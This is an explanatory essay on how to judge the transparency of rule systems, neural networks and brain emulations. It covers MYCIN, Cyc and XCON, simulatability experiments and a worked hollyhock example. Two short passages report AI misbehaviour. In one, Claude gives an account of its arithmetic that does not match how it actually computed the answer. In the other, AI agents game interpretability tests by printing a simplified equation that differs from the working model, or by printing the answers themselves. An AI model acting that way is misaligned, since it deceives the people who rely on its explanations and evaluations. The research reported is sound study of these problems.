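# Criteria for Comparing the Transparency of Rule Systems, Neural Networks and Brain Emulations

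## The three architectures and the usual ranking of their transparency

In discussions of AI, transparency means how far an inspector with access to a system's internals can find out what the system does and why. Writers on AI safety often rank kinds of system by it. They usually rank rule systems, whose knowledge consists of written statements, as transparent, and neural networks, whose knowledge consists of numbers set by training, as opaque. Brain emulations, which are computer models that copy the workings of a particular brain, are sometimes ranked as transparent because a computer holds every detail, and sometimes as opaque because nobody understands brains very well. The ranking matters because an inspector who can see how a system works can check it in ways that testing it on examples does not allow. Whether the ranking is right depends on which of several definitions of "finding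 out" is used.

### What each system stores and runs

A rule system keeps its knowledge as explicit statements, such as if-then rules or axioms in a formal logic, and applies them with a general program called an interpreter or inference engine. One example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections. Its rule base grew to about 500 rules, according to van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. If an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, Rule 36 concludes that it is bacteroides, with a strength of 0.6 on a scale where 1 is certainty. MYCIN works backward from a goal. To identify an organism, the interpreter fetches the rules that conclude something about identity and tests their conditions. If a condition depends on a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal with its own rules, and if those rules fail to supply it, the program prompts the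 physician for it.

An inspector can read any of these rules in the Lisp code that runs or in an English translation that the program generates from it. During a consultation, the physician can respond to a question by typing WHY to see the rule being tried. Typing WHY again shows the goal that rule was serving, and typing HOW shows the rules that established a given fact.

A neural network consists of a layout of artificial neurons and many numbers called weights. Designers choose the layout, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. The network takes its input as a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that gives 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The resulting values, called activations, are passed to the next layer, and the process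 repeats until the last layer produces the output.

An inspector can examine a network's stored weights or its activations as it runs. Most research on the insides of networks relies on activations. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) instead gives a language model only the weights, written out as text. The model cannot run the network, so its job is more like reading source code. Both weights and activations are numbers without labels. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a feature exists because somebody programmed it in. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of neural networks as "grown more than they are built".

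A brain emulation has to reproduce the internal causal dynamics of a brain at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a simulation, which only has to match the outputs. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

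To build an emulation, researchers record the activity of the living brain, slice and image it after death to obtain the connectome (a map of its neurons and the synapses between them), and then fit a computer model to both sets of data. The resulting model consists of the connectome plus equations and parameters for the neurons and synapses. A model neuron may be a simple unit that sums its input and fires at a threshold, or a set of equations that track individual kinds of ion channel. Synapses may have fixed strengths or may strengthen and weaken with use, in which case the stored model changes as it runs. The computer runs the emulation by repeatedly calculating the next state of all these parts from the present one, with input from real or simulated senses. An inspector could stop it at any moment and read the state of any neuron, which no recording method allows across a whole living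 brain. Emulation of mouse and human brains is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Access, understanding and explanation

An inspector with the right permissions can open the files that store the rules, the weights or the emulated synapses, so the three architectures are equally transparent in the sense that every bit can be read. They differ in how much the inspector understands after reading the files.

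*How the machine thinks*, an article about algorithms such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity. A company or state may keep an algorithm secret, the person looking may lack the technical training to understand it, or the algorithm may be hard to understand because of how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. Disclosure and education can address the first two. Comparisons between architectures concern the third, which remains even for an expert with access to every file.

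Brain emulation is the most extreme case. In *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Luke Muehlhauser writes that an emulation built today would be mostly a black box, a system known only by its inputs and outputs, even though the computer would hold all its information and database tools could search it. This is because neuroscience has so far explained little of how the brain works, and one can copy a mechanism without knowing what its parts are for. Muehlhauser expected emulations to become more transparent, because neuroscience would advance before anyone built one and a working emulation would speed up neuroscience further.

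People can have full access to a rule system, too, without understanding how it behaves. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe Cyc, a four-decade project to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. It holds tens of millions of assertions and uses more than 1,100 specialised modules to reason about them, with a general theorem prover originally included as a last resort. The team had written the system and could read every line of it, but Lenat recounts in a footnote that they noticed, from watching it run, that over a million queries in a row had reached the theorem prover and timed out. This had been going on for decades. When they switched the prover off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

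A second distinction is between how a system works and what can be said about its outputs afterwards. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) uses "transparency" only for the first and calls the second post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without describing the mechanism. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an example. Researchers traced how Anthropic's language model Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn separately how to do it.

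Lipton points out that the processes by which humans make decisions may be distinct from those by which they explain them. He thinks humans are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense, through explanations given after the fact. An emulated person could therefore give reasons for everything it did without making the emulation any more transparent.

MYCIN's answers to WHY are much closer to the mechanism, because the program assembles them from the rules it is using. But Scott, Clancey and colleagues found in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that printing rules was not enough. The explanation program also needed a record of the consultation, with each goal, each rule tried and the reason a rule failed, and it needed information about how the interpreter picks rules. MYCIN's developers wrote that information by hand into separate routines, one for each type of question, instead of having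 the program read the interpreter's code. If someone changed the interpreter without updating the routines, the explanations would be wrong but still sound right.

Looking inside a neural network does not remove this danger either. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describes a key challenge as distinguishing explanations that match the network's real computation from those that people merely find convincing, and notes that the field has no accepted metric for doing so. The Anthropic tracing work captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

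Lipton divides transparency into three criteria. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state separately. It is *algorithmically transparent* if a person understands the procedure that produced the model well enough to predict what it will yield, for example that training will always arrive at the same solution.

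### The common view and its open questions

Muehlhauser's post summarises what he calls a common view, partly to question it. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but people who can inspect the system can also use other methods, such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. It also holds that logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones and that, unfortunately, many of the most powerful methods are among the least transparent.

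A commenter under *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, the forum version of the post, uses quicksort to show how inspection can reveal what testing misses. Quicksort, a standard sorting routine, is fast on nearly every list. Someone who tests it on a thousand random lists will probably conclude that it is always fast, but studying the code would let them construct one of the rare lists that slow it down badly and use that list to attack the system.

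Muehlhauser's evidence for the ranking is mostly expert judgement. Galliers (1988) argues that a theory in logical axioms is open to examination because each statement has a precise meaning. Rodvold (1999) holds that developers learn little from inspecting a network's weights about why it produced a certain result. Nusser (2009) reports that specialists in safety-related fields distrust even very accurate networks, because nobody can prove that a network will do well on every possible input. These are sensible observations about what the statements in each kind of system look like, but they do not measure what inspectors find out. Muehlhauser also cites Fox's (1993) caution that a formal proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to foresee the hazards.

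The best-known example of the contrast comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. The algorithm is not given applicants' race, yet approvals for black applicants keep falling. When ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to understand why. If it is a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) or a Bayesian network (a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities), an auditor may discover that it uses addresses in poor areas where applicants were born or used to live.

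The auditor can learn from the ten applications alone, without looking inside the algorithm, that it discriminates. The auditor inspects the algorithm to find the cause, and how easy that is depends heavily on the size of the tree. In a tree with a dozen tests, the auditor would easily notice the address. In one with a million tests, where the address appears in thousands of places and always in combination with something else, the auditor might be little better off than with the network.

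The first of three questions that Muehlhauser leaves open is about scale. A logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but he asks whether the same holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. He gives no answer, but points out that one can at least query the Bayesian network for what it "believes about X", which may not be possible with the rules. One commenter objected that this assumes a node that means X, and an inspector who knows which node it is. Another replied that such networks can answer many queries that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. They can, but the inspector still has to know which variables stand for A and B.

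Cyc is a real rule system with far more than 100,000 rules, and its record on transparency is mixed. Lenat and Marcus report that it produces a complete step-by-step trace of each argument, with the source of every fact and rule in it. That is a strong result at any scale for explaining why Cyc gave a particular answer. It is harder to know what else Cyc will conclude, because a single step of reasoning from what it already knows could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, far too many for anyone to read.

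Muehlhauser also asks whether the categories predict transparency, since one can express the same probabilistic model of the world either in logic or as a Bayesian network. He concedes in a note that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network. Finally, he asks how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from its interface. The two seem hard to separate in MYCIN. Without the English translations and the WHY command, a physician would face 500 Lisp expressions, though the rules would be the same. Yet the translator was practical only because the rules were regular. As Scott and colleagues explain, every rule used parts from a library of 60, so a template for each part was enough to translate them all.

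### One function in three forms

A small example makes it easier to judge whether categories matter. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) use the toy problem of telling common hollyhocks from other flowers by four yes-or-no features. The features are deciduous foliage (x1), heart-shaped leaves (x2), large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4), each 1 if present and 0 if not. A flower is a hollyhock if x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)), which holds for five of the sixteen possible combinations.

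As a rule system this becomes an ordered list, in which the first rule that matches decides:

1. If x1 and x2, yes.
2. If not x1, no.
3. If x3 and x4, yes.
4. Otherwise, no.

As a decision tree, it asks about one feature at a time:

```
x1?
├─ 0: no
└─ 1: x2?
      ├─ 1: yes
      └─ 0: x3?
            ├─ 0: no
            └─ 1: x4?
                  ├─ 0: no
                  └─ 1: yes
```

For the neural version Audemard and colleagues draw a network with a hidden layer, but this function needs only one artificial neuron. It fires, meaning yes, when

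3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

A flower with deciduous foliage, large flowers and a light green stem, but without heart-shaped leaves, is written (1, 0, 1, 1). In the list, rules 1 and 2 do not match and rule 3 gives yes. The tree goes from x1 to x2 to x3 to x4 and ends at yes. The neuron's sum is 3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5, so it fires. A flower with every feature except deciduous foliage is written (0, 1, 1, 1). Rule 2 gives no, the tree gives no at its first test, and the neuron's sum is 0 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is one below the threshold, so it does not fire.

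The forms also agree on the other fourteen inputs, and the weights show why. Without x1, the sum cannot exceed 4. With x1, the remaining features must contribute at least 2, which x2 does alone and x3 and x4 do only together. A reader can check the neuron about as fast as the list, so at this size the label "neural network" is no guide to transparency. There is no fourth version for a brain emulation. An emulated botanist could presumably sort all sixteen cases, but nobody could yet identify the neurons that do it.

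## Simulatability: whether a person can work through the whole model

The hollyhock neuron is simulatable, because anyone who can add can work out its answer in a few seconds. Lipton starts from a stricter idea, that a person can contemplate the entire model at once, and makes it concrete with step-by-step calculation. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) give an example of how this ability is useful in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. A defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine learning model may want to check the calculation, and to argue about how much the score would change if one fact about the client were slightly different.

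Lipton writes that a linear model with enough features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could each be less transparent than a compact neural network, so he does not tie simulatability to any kind of model. He also points out that size can mean the size of the whole model or the length of one run. A balanced decision tree with a million leaves takes weeks to read, but any one input passes through only 20 tests, so the tree is simulatable only by the second measure. Lipton leaves open what counts as a reasonable time, though he thinks the limits of human thought confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude.

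### Counting the steps of one run

Simulatability can be measured by counting the operations a person must perform. For the hollyhock rule list, each feature check counts as one operation, and the reader drops a rule as soon as one of its conditions fails. The flower (1, 0, 1, 1) then takes five checks: two for rule 1, one for rule 2 and two for rule 3. A flower without deciduous foliage takes two checks. The average over all sixteen combinations of feature values is about 2.6 checks.

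The neuron takes eight operations per flower: four multiplications, three additions and a comparison with 5. A reader can skip the two multiplications by 1, which leaves six. The list takes fewer operations, but a person can easily work through either.

The number of steps depends on what counts as a step. Slack and colleagues count the operations a computer program performs when it runs the model. At each branch of a tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf and makes a comparison. It performs two more operations at the leaf, so a path with *d* tests takes 3*d* + 2 operations. Their example inputs at depths 5 and 10 therefore take 17 and 32 operations. The hollyhock tree would take 14 for the flower (1, 0, 1, 1), although a person answers only four questions.

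### What people manage in experiments

Slack and colleagues tested whether people can work through a whole model. They recruited 1,000 participants online and analysed the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried properly. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of the features converted into a probability. The models had two to five features with no real-world meaning, and the networks had only three neurons in each hidden layer. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other models, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for every product and sum.

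After answering, participants saw a slightly changed input and had to say what the model would output for it. For this "what if" question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no new blanks to fill in. Half the correct answers to each question were yes, so guessing would get about 465 of 930 right.

| Model | Correct output | Correct "what if" answer | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
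| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did best with trees, and on the "what if" question about networks they did no better than chance. The difference between regressions and networks in the first column is too small to rule out chance. If everyone who could not do the task guessed, only about 54 percent of participants worked out the output even for the tree, compared with 27 percent for the regression and 20 percent for the network. Some people spent more than half an hour on a network.

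Participants consistently failed with the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations. They are cautious about this figure because the operation counts of the regressions and the networks did not overlap, and no participant received a tree or a regression with as many operations as the largest networks. Participants may have failed because the calculations were long or because of something particular to networks. Trees were the only type of model for which accuracy clearly fell as the operation count rose.

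Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, avoided this problem by varying the size of rule systems alone. The rules specified which meals or medicines would suit fictional aliens, so prior knowledge did not help. They recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions. Increasing the rules from two lines to ten had no significant effect on accuracy. Each extra line added about a second to the time taken to answer correctly, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings.

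New concepts slowed participants more. When the rules defined a named combination of conditions and then referred to it by name, each one added about six seconds. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled the combinations out every time, the opposite of what the researchers expected. People can evidently work through ten rules, at least if they have passed a practice test and know that accuracy comes before speed.

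People may also fail to simulate a model that they could easily work through. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants on a model that predicts apartment prices in New York. One version needs four operations. It multiplies the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the square footage by $1,000, adds the results and subtracts $260,000. The other version uses eight features and needs sixteen operations. Both gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predictions.

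In the first experiment, with about 250 people in each group, participants guessed what the model would predict for new apartments. Those who saw the two-feature formula came closest. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula and had only the examples from the training round. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but it came out the same way in a second experiment with 750 people. The eight-feature formula takes sixteen operations, far fewer than 100, but participants didn't have to do the arithmetic, and most presumably estimated.

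Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see that it added $350,000 per bathroom corrected the price less than those who could not. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out the odd layout, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible numbers had overloaded people's attention. An inspector can therefore overlook an error in a model even when it is simple enough to simulate.

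### Counting parts instead of steps

Experiments are slow, and some researchers would prefer a number they can calculate directly from the model. To compare different classes of model, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) propose "decision complexity" in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*. They define it as the minimum number of parameters a trained classifier needs to make a prediction on a new case. They count all the nodes in a tree, including the leaves; the features in a linear model, plus one if there is a constant; and the connections in a neural network.

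The hollyhock tree has four tests and five leaves, so its decision complexity is 9. The neuron scores 4 as a network, or 5 as a linear model with the threshold included. The neuron is simpler than the tree by this measure, but the tree takes fewer steps to run because it never needs more than four tests. The two measures differ because classifying a flower uses at most five of the tree's nine nodes, so counting all nine measures the tree's size rather than the work of using it. Jo and colleagues do not include rule lists among their examples. The hollyhock list could score 4 for its rules or 5 for its conditions.

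There is also no clear reason to count a rule and a connection as one unit each. A connection stands for one multiplication and one addition, while MYCIN's Rule 36 has three conditions, any of which can lead to other rules. Counting conditions instead of rules does not solve this, because conditions differ too. Even within rule systems, the experiments by Lage and colleagues found that one new concept slowed people about as much as six extra lines. Similar experiments would be needed to work out how many connections equal one rule, and the number would probably change with the display and with people's training.

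*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) defines one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. Counting mistakes allows a fair comparison between a decision tree and a neural network without converting their sizes to a common unit, provided that both are small enough for a person to work through. The paper also quotes Pazzani's (2000) complaint that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

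### The gap at the scale of general AI

For the systems that people worry about in AI safety, the choice of unit hardly matters because the numbers are so large. One example is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one of the language models in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on how well such models explain their own behaviour. The model's name indicates that it has 397 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). At one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, a token takes about 34 billion operations.

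Suppose that a human brain emulation has around 100 trillion synapses and needs only one operation per synapse for each simulated second. A real emulation would need far more operations. For a system of 100,000 rules, suppose that each rule has three conditions, like Rule 36, and that the person checks every condition once.

| Calculation | Operations | Time at one operation per second, without breaks |
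|---|---|---|
| Hollyhock neuron, one flower | 8 | 8 seconds |
| Suggested human limit | about 100 | under 2 minutes |
| 100,000 rules, one pass | 300,000 | 3.5 days |
| Language model, one token | 34 billion | about 1,100 years |
| Emulated human brain, one second | 100 trillion | about 3 million years |

These figures are rough, but the gaps are too wide for better estimates to close. One pass over the rules is 3,000 times the suggested limit, one token is 340 million times the limit, and one second of brain activity is a trillion times the limit. If "reasonable time" were extended to about two working weeks, the rules would count as simulatable, but the language model still would not. Someone who did one operation a second for a 40-year career would complete less than one percent of the computation for a single token.

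Mistakes are a further obstacle. A person who makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps has about a 90 percent chance of completing 100 steps correctly, but practically no chance of completing 300,000 correctly.

The table's rows describe systems that do very different jobs, so its apparent ranking of rule systems first is not a like-for-like comparison. Nobody has built a rule system that can do what a current language model does, so nobody knows how many rules one would need. Cyc is still much narrower than a language model, and reading its assertions at three seconds each would take about a year for every ten million. In the hollyhock example, where the neuron and the list do the same job, the neuron takes 1.6 to 4 times as many steps.

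Form makes some difference, because some systems can skip more of their parts than others. MYCIN's interpreter fetches only the rules that bear on its current goal. Even in a system with 100,000 rules, a person might follow the finished argument for one conclusion in a few dozen checks, as long as the computer had already found the right rules. A standard neural network uses almost all of its weights for every answer. The Qwen model uses only about 4 percent of its parameters for any given token, but that is still far too many for a person to work through.

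Simulatability therefore depends mostly on a model's size. A short rule list is easier to work through than a long one, and a small network is easier than a large one. Forms of model that use only a small part of their content in a given run are also somewhat easier. The criterion provides no general ranking of rule systems, networks and emulations, and at the scale of general AI none of them is simulatable.

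### Predicting instead of executing

Someone who worked through 34 billion operations would end up with one token, which a computer could have supplied at once. This suggests that what matters is whether a person can predict what the model will do, rather than carry out its steps. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) defines simulatability this way. This definition can be used for models of any size, since people can predict a system without running it in their heads.

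Hase and Bansal tested neural networks that judged whether film reviews were positive or whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In one test, participants studied examples of a network's outputs and predicted its output on new inputs, then predicted again after seeing the same examples with explanations. The networks were wrong on half the inputs in this test, so participants could not succeed just by knowing the right answer. In another test, participants saw an input with its output and predicted the network's output if the input changed.

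The 32 students gave 2,166 responses. Before they saw any explanations, they predicted the network's output correctly 63 percent of the time on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. The five kinds of explanation mostly made little difference. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. A method that shows the most similar learned example raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points. No other change was clearly different from zero, and one would expect about one false positive in twenty overlapping comparisons. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

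People's accuracy before they see the explanations is a black-box baseline, which measures how well they can answer from inputs and outputs alone. The baseline is needed because people can often predict what an old friend will say without knowing anything about the friend's neurons, and they could do the same with an emulation of that friend. Prediction is evidence of transparency only to the extent that access to the internals improves it.

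Recent studies use language models as the predictors, which is cheaper but has the same problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, again with half of the classifiers' answers wrong. Predictors given only a task description and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several data sets, where always giving the right answer would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor has to match at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, which it apparently does by solving the task itself and making the same errors. A human predicting an emulated human would have a similar advantage.

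Adding explanations brought small gains for three of the four language models and none for the fourth. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels like "Class 1" to stop the predictors from solving the task directly, the best-scoring "explanation" only revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues point out that this does not explain how the classifier works.

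Results for language models' explanations of themselves are mixed. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* that these explanations helped users predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from the original models gave five AI predictors no advantage over reading the transcript alone. Explanations from models with extra training helped the weaker predictors but hurt the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

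Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) come closest to comparing architectures in *Agentic-imodels*. They gave GPT-4o, a language model, only the printed description of a fitted model and asked it questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. It answered 69 percent of 157 test questions correctly for a linear regression, 66 percent for a small tree and 17 percent for TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. Larger models were harder for GPT-4o to work through, as they are for people. In a related set of questions, it passed 90 percent of the simplest prediction tests but only 24 percent of those involving twelve features.

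These scores depend heavily on what the software prints. Singh and colleagues also had AI agents design new models to score well on such questions. One of these, HingeEBM, reached 71 percent while predicting almost as accurately as TabPFN, partly by printing a simplified linear equation while a more exact model makes the predictions. Some other designs scored well on the development questions by printing the answers.

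## Decomposability: whether each part has a meaning by itself

An inspector might understand a large model piece by piece, even though nobody can work through it from start to finish. Lipton's second criterion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have a meaning by itself. In a hospital's decision tree, one node might represent all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, each weight might represent how strongly one feature is associated with the outcome.

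The inputs need meanings too. Lipton notes that this requirement will disqualify some models with anonymous or heavily engineered features. Slack and colleagues gave participants models whose features had no real-world meaning, so none of the models was decomposable, yet people could simulate some of them.

Lipton also warns that weights can seem more meaningful than they are. His example is a model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. Suppose that 80 of 100 old people and 20 of 100 young people have had the vaccine, and that it halves the risk, from 40 to 20 percent for the old and from 4 to 2 percent for the young. About 16 percent of vaccinated people then catch flu, compared with 11 percent of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model with vaccination as its only feature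 therefore gives it a positive weight, but the weight becomes negative if age is added.

Both weights correctly describe what their models do, but only the negative one indicates what the vaccine does. An inspector who wants to know how a model works needs to know only what each part does in the model, though even that can depend on the other parts.

### Rules and weights read one at a time

The hollyhock example has meaningful inputs, such as heart-shaped leaves and a light green stem. But its third rule, that a plant with large flowers (x3) and a light green stem (x4) is a hollyhock, is false when read alone. Four of the sixteen input combinations have both features, and only the two with deciduous foliage (x1) are hollyhocks. The rule works in the list because rule 2 has already rejected everything without deciduous foliage. Rule 1 has also accepted everything with both deciduous foliage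 and heart-shaped leaves (x2), so rule 3 decides only one case, (1, 0, 1, 1). Rule 4, "otherwise, no", has no meaning without the rules above it.

This list is easy to repair. The rules "if x1 and x2, yes" and "if x1 and x3 and x4, yes" are each true by themselves and work in either order, with "no" as the answer when neither applies. Together they have five conditions, as many as the original list. A repair can make a list longer, because a rule may have to repeat the exceptions that earlier rules dealt with. One order-free version that Audemard and colleagues give for the same concept has 14 conditions.

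The neuron fires when 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5. Heart-shaped leaves have a weight of 2, which means nothing without the threshold and the other weights. If the threshold were 2, heart-shaped leaves alone would be enough for a yes. If it were 7, a plant would need all four features. At 5, the leaves change the answer for three of the eight combinations of the other features, those with deciduous foliage and at most one of the remaining two. Doubling every weight and the threshold would raise the weight on the leaves to 4 but leave all sixteen answers the same.

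Some weights can be understood by themselves. In the apartment-price formula that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested, each bathroom adds $350,000 to the predicted price, whatever the apartment's other features. The effect is always the same because the model only adds up the contributions and has no threshold.

Many rule systems don't run their rules in a fixed order. The program finds all the rules whose conditions currently hold, picks one to run, updates its facts and starts again. The method for picking is called conflict resolution. *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of lecture notes, lists several strategies, including preferring rules that use the newest facts and not running the same rule twice. Another common strategy is to prefer the rule with the most specific conditions.

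Suppose a program holds the four hollyhock rules in no particular order and stops at the first answer. A user describes a plant with large flowers and a light green stem, but without deciduous foliage or heart-shaped leaves. Rule 2 gives the answer no, and rule 3 gives yes. If the program applies the rule with more conditions, it uses rule 3 and gets the wrong answer. If it applies the rule that matches the newest facts, the answer depends on which feature the user typed last. The rules are as readable as before, but a reader can't tell from them what the program will do.

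### Control knowledge in MYCIN's rules

MYCIN tries every rule that bears on a goal, so it doesn't have to choose among them. But its rules depend on one another in other ways, which people discovered when they tried to teach with them. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) describes GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The developers expected rules acquired from experts to make sense to students, and were surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations helped the students.

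Rule 535 shows part of the problem. It has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, the rule concludes that the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, with a strength of 0.3, or *E. coli*, with a strength of 0.2. Only the fifth condition is evidence for these bacteria. The first three set the context and make MYCIN settle broad questions before narrow ones. The fourth keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. If the last two conditions were swapped, the program would ask that question, even though the rule would be logically the same. The notation doesn't distinguish these roles. Clancey found that the vast majority of MYCIN's rules had only one condition left after he removed those that set the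 context or prevented pointless questions.

The strengths also have mixed meanings. According to Clancey, in rules about causes they generally combine how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment. A reader cannot separate these two factors in the 0.3 in Rule 535.

Rule 86 is MYCIN's counterpart to the third hollyhock rule. It applies if the laboratory took the culture more than two days ago and MYCIN has not determined whether the organism needs oxygen. MYCIN tries this rule only after the ordinary rules for that question, so the second condition means that none of them produced a conclusion. A reader therefore has to know all of those rules to know when Rule 86 applies.

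Some of MYCIN's behaviour has no medical reason. The program tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order people entered them. It considers alcoholism before steroids because Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. Other behaviour has a good reason that no rule states. Clancey listed MYCIN's goals in the order it settled them and found a sensible strategy. The program established first that there was an infection, then that it was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. The people who wrote the rules had built this strategy into the order of the conditions without writing it down. The rules also do not state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

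MYCIN's rules also leave out why they are true. One rule bars MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight but doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens teeth. A physician who knows this might still prescribe it to a child whose infection could be fatal, but MYCIN has no basis for making the exception. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe this as typical of expert systems of the time, which mostly relied on ready-made tactics instead of first principles.

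The missing knowledge mattered for changing MYCIN as well as for teaching from it, although the program diagnosed infections well without it and correctly reported which rules led to a conclusion. MYCIN's designers had chosen simple, uniform rules so that the program would be easy to modify, but Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that people other than the original authors found it hard to modify. When he and his colleagues reorganised the rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with those authors to work out what the rules' conditions were for.

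NEOMYCIN has separate, general rules for its strategy, such as one for pursuing unusual causes of a disease, and it labels relations such as cause and subtype. Clancey also wanted explanations to justify each rule. In his 1993 retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, he calls such justifications post-hoc design rationales. They help later readers see why someone wrote a rule, but they do not prove it correct.

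### Maintaining XCON

R1, a larger rule system later known as XCON, had more trouble. It configured VAX-11 computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which used it regularly from January 1980. McDermott's *The Formative Years* explains that R1 took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to make the order complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

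*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it. Wright (1993) says the most serious drawback of the original system was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid.

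The amount of change to XCON is weak evidence about its transparency, because DEC kept introducing new products and any kind of program would have needed constant updates. Wright cites DEC's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year. The growing difficulty of making the changes is better evidence. XCON ran on OPS5, a language that uses conflict resolution, so whether a new rule ran could depend on which other rules matched at the same time. Its 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs. Most pairs would never compete, but someone adding a rule had to know which ones would. The difficulty probably had other causes too, since most programs become harder to change as they grow.

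### More features than neurons

No one specifies what each neuron in a trained network responds to, so an inspector has to discover it. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network whose features are untangled.

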